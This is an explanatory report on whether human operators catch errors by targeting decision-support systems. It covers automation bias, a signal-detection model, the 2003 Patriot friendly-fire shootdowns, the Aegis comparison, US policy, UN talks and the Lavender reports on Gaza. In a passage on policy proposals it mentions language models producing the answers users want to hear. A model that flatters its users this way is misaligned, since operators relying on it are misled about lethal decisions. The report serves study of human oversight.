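# How training, interface design and trust affect whether operators catch machine errors in targeting

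## Targeting recommendations and how a person catches or misses an error

In military targeting, armed forces choose whom or what to attack, match a weapon to each target and assess the result. For a long time, analysts searched for targets by hand in photographs, intercepted messages and reports from informants. Several armed forces now give part of this work to decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, Ukraine in its war with Russia, and the United States in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. Some recommendations are wrong, and the armed forces rely on the people who receive them to notice the errors.

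Unlike decision-support systems, autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if an operator believes the output and acts on it. An operator is anyone who reviews or approves the system's output, whether an analyst, a targeting officer or a commander.

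### From sensor to approval

Armed forces describe their targeting procedures differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines into four phases: commanders set objectives, staffs find targets and put them on lists, units carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage. The phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. Decision-support systems can be used in any phase, though using them to set objectives is probably still mostly an aspiration. Most target recommendations come in the second phase.

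A target usually begins as sensor data, such as satellite images, drone video, radar returns or intercepted signals. Far more arrives than people can examine. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. So a computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, searches the images first and marks what it finds. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software of this kind, a possible target appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

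A detection is a claim that something is there, and nomination turns that claim into a proposal to attack. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets, because each brings its own difficulties. The distinction also matters for operators, because confirming that a detected object is a truck is easier than judging whether the truck carries rockets for an enemy unit.

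Staff then build a file on the nominated target. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, sets five standards for the basic stage: identification, location, function, significance and description. The target stays on a list of candidates until somebody validates it.

Vetting checks the intelligence behind a proposed target, for instance whether a building still houses the headquarters named in the file. US forces do not vet every target. Commanders ask the intelligence agencies to vet those that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that civilians may also use, because vetting all of them would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the risky ones. Validation then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war.

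Under NATO doctrine, calling something a "target" does not imply that forces may lawfully attack it. Before any engagement, someone has to assess military necessity, distinction (whether the person or object is military or civilian), proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain) and precautions. A decision-support system may estimate the blast or the number of people nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that planners may take such output into account, but holds that technical indicators can never replace the human judgement the law requires.

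Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes who does this work in an American headquarters, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A weaponeer matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units. US policy still requires humans to select every target.

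Software can shorten this considerably. At an exercise in January 2023, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps showed that it could complete the approval and review of a sensitive target within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

A wrong recommendation has to pass several people before it kills anyone. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers that is sympathetic to the Israeli military, relies on this point. It says the Israeli systems are confined to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which other staff corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review both the facts and the law. How much protection this gives depends on what the later reviewers look at. A lawyer who goes back to the imagery provides a second check on the identification. But if the lawyer reads only the analyst's file, and the file wrongly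 describes a house as a command post, the lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve a strike on a house.

### Four kinds of machine error

The simplest error is a misclassified object. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The Patriot is a weapon and has an automatic mode, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that in manual mode the human operator decides whether to engage. The operator is then in much the same position as an analyst with a yellow box on the screen.

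A system can also wrongly link a person to an armed group. Some systems search phone records, movements and contacts for people whose pattern of life resembles that of suspected fighters. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly helps to generate lists of suspected combatants. These systems infer membership from resemblance, which can have innocent causes. A paramedic may travel to the same places as the fighters he treats, and a brother may use a fighter's old phone. An operator cannot see this kind of mistake in an image, so someone has to ask what else would explain the pattern.

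In other cases, the analysis is sound but relies on outdated records. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base. According to Defense One, it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike, and US officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Still, decision-support software that works as intended can recommend a school as a target if its database is out of date.

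The newest kind of error is false text generated by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which write fluently whether or not the content is true. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. A headline in The Intercept described its advice on airstrikes as "worthless". An expert in munitions can spot bad advice about bombs, but it would be harder to catch an error in a summary of twenty intelligence reports that places an enemy commander in a building when none of the reports does. The operator would have to read the reports to find the error, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

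*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) observes that AI errors at present are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. All four examples fit this pattern. No single check will catch every such error, because depending on the error, the operator may need to look again at the image, check the date of the record, or read the original report.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

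Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong machine advice; Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the Patriot missile system as their example. In an omission error, the operator fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a map of protected sites leaves out a clinic beside the target, the targeting officer may assume that no protected site is there and not check further.

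Complacency, a related problem, is monitoring a system too little because one assumes that it works. It can go unnoticed for a long time, because an analyst who confirms every label without looking makes no errors on a day when every label is right, and has the same record for that day as a careful colleague.

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject machine advice that is right or better than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that this aversion can persist even when users have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than other sources. In targeting, a missile launcher may survive to fire as a result, or an officer may dismiss a correct warning about civilians.

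Calibrated trust lies between too much trust and too little, and it matches how well the system performs on the task and in the conditions at hand. Performance can vary with those conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), for example, reports that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps said they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. An operator who trusted that algorithm equally every day would have trusted it too much on some days or too little on others.

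### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Good advice used | Good advice lost |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Error approved (commission error) | Error caught |

Filling in such a table requires a definition of "wrong" advice. Here it means that the person or object is not what the system identified. By this definition, an operator who rejects a correctly identified rocket launcher because it stands beside a full hospital has rejected good advice, even though the law may require the rejection. Researchers who study oversight of AI in other fields face the same difficulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, who ask whether people can detect unfair output, stress that one must first choose a standard of fairness. Omission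 errors fit the table only if one treats the absence of an alert as advice that nothing is amiss.

The table separates two abilities that people conflate when they call an operator "careful". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise. In this model, an operator who has checked a recommendation is left with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the levels of doubt overlap because some wrong recommendations look convincing and some right ones look odd.

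Sensitivity is how well an operator tells wrong recommendations from right ones, or in the model's terms how far apart the two groups lie on the scale of doubt. The rejection threshold is how much doubt the operator needs before rejecting a recommendation. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 5% gives about −1.64, and a share of 71% gives about 0.55. An operator who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. Such an operator may look strict by rejecting many recommendations, but the checking adds nothing, because rejecting the same number at random would work just as well. The formula assumes that doubt follows a bell curve of the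 same width for right and wrong advice, which is only roughly true of real operators.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Three operators each review the full set.

| Operator | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ | Approvals | Wrong ones among the approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | about 1.4 | 915 | 60 |
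| B | 71 of 100 | 180 of 900 | about 1.4 | 749 | 29 |
| C | 71 of 100 | 45 of 900 | about 2.2 | 884 | 29 |

Operator A rejects 40% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice, so d′ is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4. Without a check, 10% of the approved targets would be wrong. A's review lowers that to 6.6%, but A still approves 60 of the 100 wrong targets.

Operator B tells wrong recommendations from right ones only as well as A does, but needs less doubt to reject one. B approves 29 wrong recommendations, half as many as A, but also rejects 180 right ones, four times as many as A. Lowering the threshold further means rejecting even more right recommendations for each additional error caught. To catch 90 of the 100 errors with this sensitivity, an operator would have to reject about 410 of the 900 right recommendations.

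Operator C catches as many errors as B and rejects no more correct recommendations than A. C can do this only because C is better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, as measured by a d′ of 2.2. If C also wanted to catch 90 errors, C would have to reject about 160 correct recommendations.

Which threshold is better, A's or B's, depends on how bad each mistake is, and commanders make that judgement whether or not they put a number on it. In the model, total harm is lowest when the threshold is set where the odds that a recommendation is wrong equal the harm of losing a right one divided by the harm of approving a wrong one. By the invented figures, A behaves as if approving a wrong target were about 2.4 times as bad as losing a right one, and B as if it were about seven times as bad. Even B looks far too lenient if the wrong target is a school and the right one a parked truck,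 while A's choice is easier to defend if the right target is a battery about to fire on a city.

### What moves the threshold and what raises sensitivity

Changing only how much operators trust a system moves the threshold. A briefing on the machine's failures would tend to turn A into B, and one that praises its accuracy would do the reverse. Neither gives the operator a new way to tell which recommendation is wrong. Trust that matches the system's overall accuracy has the same limit. An operator who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong can choose a sensible threshold, but still does not know which one it is.

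Operators need higher sensitivity to catch more errors without rejecting more good advice, and training and interfaces are meant to provide it. Operators must have cues that distinguish wrong advice from right, and be able to notice them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists badly designed interfaces, too little time with the information, and gaps in attention, motivation or training as obstacles. Training can provide a cue by teaching an analyst how a fuel tanker differs from a missile transporter in infrared, and an interface can provide one by showing that a building's record is ten years old. Knowledge of the system can also raise sensitivity if it is specific enough. An operator who knows that the algorithm fails in snow will doubt its advice more on snowy images, where more of the errors are, which improves both sensitivity and the accuracy of the operator's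 trust.

Some evidence from outside the military suggests that the way information is presented affects how well people catch errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned before the task, and the other varied the design of the display they used during it. Both changes affected how well participants detected errors. Checking extracted information at a computer is very different from approving a strike, so the results support the general idea more than any particular design.

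In the model, operators B and C both reject 71% of the wrong recommendations. That figure alone doesn't show whether an operator has become more discerning or merely more suspicious, so studies also need to report how many correct recommendations each operator rejected.

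## The case that prepared operators can catch errors

Operator C in the worked example catches more errors than A without losing any more good targets. Some researchers think armed forces could, with effort, produce operators like C. Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, call automation bias challenging but tractable. They trace it to users who misunderstand or overrate the system, interfaces that obscure what matters, and organisations whose orders and training encourage people to defer to the machine. Armed forces can do something about all three. The US Defense Department's rules for weapons with autonomous functions rest on a similar assumption, that trained people with controls they understand can exercise judgement over the use of force.

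Kahn and colleagues argue that much over-reliance has causes that someone could have removed before the accident happened. They also say that a human in the loop will not prevent every accident.

### What an operator needs

An operator with no other source of information can catch a machine error only by noticing some sign of it. The operator therefore needs to know how the system tends to fail, and so which signs to look for. The interface has to show the evidence behind each recommendation, or there will be no sign to see. The operator also has to trust the system enough to use it, but not so much that they stop checking.

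Suppose an analyst receives a file that marks a building as an enemy headquarters. She knows that the system often works from old records and she is willing to check, but the screen shows only a label and a score. Her knowledge can only make her more suspicious of every building, which changes her threshold for rejecting files but not her ability to tell correct files from wrong ones. If the screen showed that the record dates from 2013, but nobody had told her that old records are a common fault, she might see the date and not question it. Neither the knowledge nor the better screen helps if she trusts the system so completely that she approves each file within seconds, or so little that she rejects whatever it proposes.

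These needs depend strongly on one another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an operator examines the evidence for 90% of wrong recommendations, the screen shows a sign of the error in 90% of those, and the operator recognises the sign 90% of the time. The operator then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the errors. If the screen shows the sign only 10% of the time, the share falls to about 8%, and perfect training in recognising signs would raise it only to 9%. The calculation leaves out errors that an operator learns of in other ways, such as from a unit that can see the building.

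Kahn and colleagues describe civilian accidents in which one or another of these was missing. Boeing added flight-control software to its 737 Max without properly telling pilots about it, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots had extensive flight training but did not know how the software could fail. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the speed measurements and the autopilot shut off. So many alerts followed that the crew struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

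None of these accidents had a single cause. Some analysts of the Air France crash, for example, also thought that automation had eroded the pilots' flying skills. But the Tesla case suggests that alerts alone have limited effect on a driver who trusts the car too much. When Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023, it sent out software with more prominent warnings but required no training, and drivers could skip the written summary. American regulators opened an investigation into the remedy the following April. Kahn and colleagues recommend setting qualification standards for users instead of relying on such notices.

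Training can also cover the operators' own habits. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend that armed forces teach people how trust grows, as well as what the machine can and cannot do. They cite research showing that drivers went faster and followed other cars more closely once they had anti-lock brakes, and argue that people who know about this tendency can correct for it. They also recommend monitoring operators' performance continuously, as air forces do with aircrew, and using new systems in exercises before certifying them. Their evidence on self-correction comes mostly from road safety, so it makes the idea plausible for targeting but doesn't show that it works there.

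### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to defend against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded skies where tracks were more ambiguous. Hawley's early studies supported the view that this logic was too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual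 situations, for use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use the automatic mode.

That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army considered the results a success. In 1992, Hawley warned system and training developers against relying on the mode, but he says his warning had no effect. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

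The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when the Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings, the aircraft's flight profile as it began its descent met the Patriot computer's criteria for such missiles. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types in use worldwide. The board thought the programmers should have used much tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

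The battery also checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which friendly aircraft reply automatically to a coded radio challenge. It received no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

So the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot consoles showed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew also had little other information to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft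 with a broken transponder.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board gives about one minute, and adds that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of the Army's programme for fitting systems to their users, gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure seems better supported, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. The difference matters because a trained operator could use a minute to question the system's classification, but would have very little time to do so in ten seconds.

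The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for twelve years trained the officers who control Patriot fire mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

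According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within their procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence. These findings support the view that training and organisation are to blame, since the crew did roughly what the Army had prepared them to do.

After the Tornado shootdown, units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time to check a target first. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Hawley writes that the director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic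 mode against ballistic missiles. The order therefore allowed the first available launcher to fire, and it destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews in both cases had followed their training. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

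### How far the case supports the argument

The Patriot units met none of these three needs. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training, tactics or standing procedures. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture. After 1991 the air-defence branch had come to trust the automation without question. Personnel policy made things worse by placing inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

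General confidence in the system was also a poor guide to whether to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or by its estimate roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare misclassification would eventually cause a shootdown. Of the eleven engagements in which US Patriot units fired, two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. A crew could have seen the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly and still have had good reason to pause when it prompted them to fire.

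But training was one factor among many. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and Patriot firing doctrine and crew training together were one of them. The others included the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing communications, the Tornado's own IFF fault and the way planners had routed aircraft past the batteries. The Defense Science Board likewise cited poor identification equipment and poor data-sharing between air-defence systems, as well as the way the Army operated Patriot. A better-trained crew might have waited and saved the Tornado, or might have waited, heard nothing useful over the radio relay, and fired anyway. Proponents can fairly reply that most of the eight factors were themselves matters of design and organisation, but fixing those would take much more than a training course.

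### What the Army changed afterwards

In 2004 the commander of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the branch had come to have such incidents. Hawley's team recommended giving soldiers effective control of firing decisions and raising the crews' expertise. The Defense Science Board similarly called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. In extracts that Hawley quotes, it also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on.

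The Army then wrote new software to correct many of the faults. It also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. The center was loosely modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. In 2005 and 2006 a unit trained with these changes for an operational test.

Soldiers completed the training events without reaching the performance goals, and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, along with the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. Hawley warns that when participants in such tests are badly prepared, nobody can tell whether the results reflect the equipment, their lack of skill or both. The test therefore gives the argument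 only limited support, even though errors like those of 2003 came back after the Army had improved the design but not the people.

Hawley also gives an administrative reason for the slow progress. If a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it before the Army releases the equipment, and an independent evaluator monitors the work. If the test reveals a training fault, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible for training but cannot require a plan from them. He says developers had often dismissed problems with human performance as training issues to fix later, and that usually nobody fixed them.

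By 2007 the Army was revising its training to emphasise deliberate practice and active thinking over crew drills, and one air-defence unit had tried new training methods. Hawley called this a tentative first step. A decade later he wrote that he had become less optimistic about the safe use of highly automated systems, and that the human side was often the hardest part to fix. This counts somewhat against the view that over-reliance can be remedied, because few people had worked harder to remedy it. His account suggests that the causes can be identified, but that an army may know them for years without acting on them.

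### The comparison with the Navy's Aegis system

Kahn and colleagues try to show what organisation contributes by comparing Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify tracks manually or automatically, and can fire without human input, though a person can stop them. But the Army and Navy use them quite differently.

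| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default (2002 guidance) | Decisions by people, even when automatic functions are on |
| Identifying a track | Small crew in a battery's control van | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors |
| Training | Drills, with an emphasis on speed and trust | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |

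The Navy's approach teaches sailors how the system fails. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working properly, and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. A Patriot crew trained this way would have had a reason to doubt that the Tornado's silence meant it was hostile. But the same passage told sailors to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Under that rule, a hurried Aegis crew might also have shot down the Tornado.

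The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because almost everything else differs. A cruiser has more people to examine each track than a Patriot unit does, and is less likely to depend on a neighbour's radio. The Patriot units of 2003 were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, amid an enormous number of friendly flights. Even if the Navy had a much better record, we could not tell whether its manuals, staffing or circumstances were the reason.

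The Navy's record is not clearly better. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although Aegis had identified it correctly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that there was also a near miss and that many problems contributed, some of them systemic. The ship's strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week before, and the Houthis had responded to its first attack with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

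A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that each service's crews tracked and correctly left alone, which Kahn and colleagues do not give. They conclude that an organisation can lead its people to rely more or less on the machine, and that accidents remain possible either way. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that better preparation makes operators better at telling the machine's errors from its correct outputs, as well as more sceptical of it. Showing that would take a trial that changes the training and keeps the equipment and the task the same.

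### What the rules require

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, turns parts of the argument into requirements. Developers must give autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with a display of the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department also expects training and doctrine to teach operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A clear status display might have saved the F/A-18, since the tactical director had lost track of the mode. Protecting the Tornado crew required a way to question the classification itself, which an accurate status display may not offer.

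The directive also leaves out the systems that now propose most machine-generated targets. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the gap to a belief that this software preserves human judgement because it does not itself use force. The directive's policy on training and interfaces therefore covers a missile battery's operators but not an analyst who approves targets from a list.

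Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend the directive. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and a named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement. Systems would keep logs and readable records of their reasoning. Operators, commanders and technical staff would all learn how the systems fail, for example when an enemy feeds them false sensor data or when a language model produces the answers its users want to hear. These proposals cover knowledge and evidence fairly well. The demand for careful review is harder to put into practice, because an order to be careful does not by itself give an operator more time or better cues.

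In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a broader but weaker commitment that covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under its training clause, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to rely on it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no standard for judging whether the training worked.

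States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The 2026 draft elements from the treaty's group of governmental experts contain wording on automation bias. In November 2026 the treaty's Seventh Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee the month before.

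The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. But the mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so even a binding protocol might not set a training standard for people who approve targets that software only recommends.

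## The case that operators will defer to the machine

A rule that a person must approve each target protects civilians only if that person examines the target. Many legal scholars, researchers on human control of weapons and humanitarian organisations expect this examination to become a formality once a machine recommends the targets. They include Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo in law, and Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze in research on human control. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, works out what this would mean for the criminal responsibility of an operator who misses a machine's error. Lauren Kahn's work with colleagues at CSET treats automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as manageable, but Kahn (2025) shares part of the concern, writing in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of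 Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security.

Even a competent, conscientious analyst who receives dozens of recommendations a day, most of them right, has several reasons to accept the next one.

### Why approval may become a formality

An analyst who starts from a recommendation asks whether anything rules out the person the system has named. That is easier to settle on thin evidence than the question of who is using a phone, which an analyst starting from raw intelligence has to ask. Coco quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that people tend to accept a default, so the human's final decision may be artificial if a machine has already scanned the area, picked the target and proposed the angle of attack.

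A display can narrow the question further. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, reports a soldier's account of software his unit used to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast with the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed a green light if occupancy was 25% or less. The soldier objected that this missed switched-off phones and children without phones. A commander who saw only the green light would have had no prompt to ask about either.

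Accepting a recommendation also takes almost no effort, while checking a name may require the analyst to open the raw intelligence, listen to calls or request a new image. Most checks only confirm what the screen already showed. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, even a perfect checker finds nothing wrong with the other 99. Coco cites research in which people watched reliable systems less closely than unreliable ones, and were more prone to over-trust when they had other tasks to do at the same time. A more accurate system could therefore lead operators to approve more errors. Suppose an upgrade halves the wrong recommendations from 100 to 50, but the operators relax and catch 10% of them instead of 60%. They would then approve 45 errors instead of 40.

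Operators can also defer because they feel that the decision belongs partly to someone or something else. Coco notes that people put in less effort when they feel this way, and that relying on an inanimate object's assessment can make a lethal decision seem more reasonable and legitimate. Colleagues can defer to each other in the same way. If three reviewers each catch half of all errors, one error in eight gets past them when they work independently, but half do when the second and third simply trust the first.

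Finally, an operator who rejects advice may have to explain why to a superior, whereas one who accepts it usually does not. Coco expects military hierarchy and the knowledge of how much the armed force has spent on the system to strengthen this pressure. An analyst who rejects a target that is in fact a rocket crew may have to answer for the rockets it fires later, but one who approves the wrong house can say that the system recommended it. Former officers told the Post, in the article the NZ Herald republished, that the leaders of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had removed several commanders they considered resistant to AI. Junior analysts had also found it harder to take a warning straight to the top. Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain their approvals in full as well. That would even out the burden, but the effect would be lost if operators began to paste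 in the same explanation each time.

### The Lavender reports

Critics most often cite the case of Lavender, a system that rates people in Gaza by how closely they resemble known militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100, and that anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 names.

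According to these officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had picked a name. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he checked dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each to make sure the person was a man. He described his contribution as a stamp of approval.

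This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, since the army assumed that the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no female members, but not a man listed by mistake. The officers said the people listed by mistake included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. An operator who followed the procedure had a sensitivity of zero for the men among them, however carefully he listened to the voice on the line.

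The 90% figure also needs some care because it holds only for the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short, which would normally let in a larger share of people who were not militants. The figure also depends on who counts as a Hamas operative. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since a sample of 300, for example, would have a margin of error of only three or four percentage points.

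The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a written response to The Guardian, the IDF said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

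A lecture that +972 obtained is hard to reconcile with part of this denial. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it likely that the IDF used software to make predictions about individuals, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed those predictions in the autumn of 2023. The directives do not show this either, because analysts under pressure may not have followed them.

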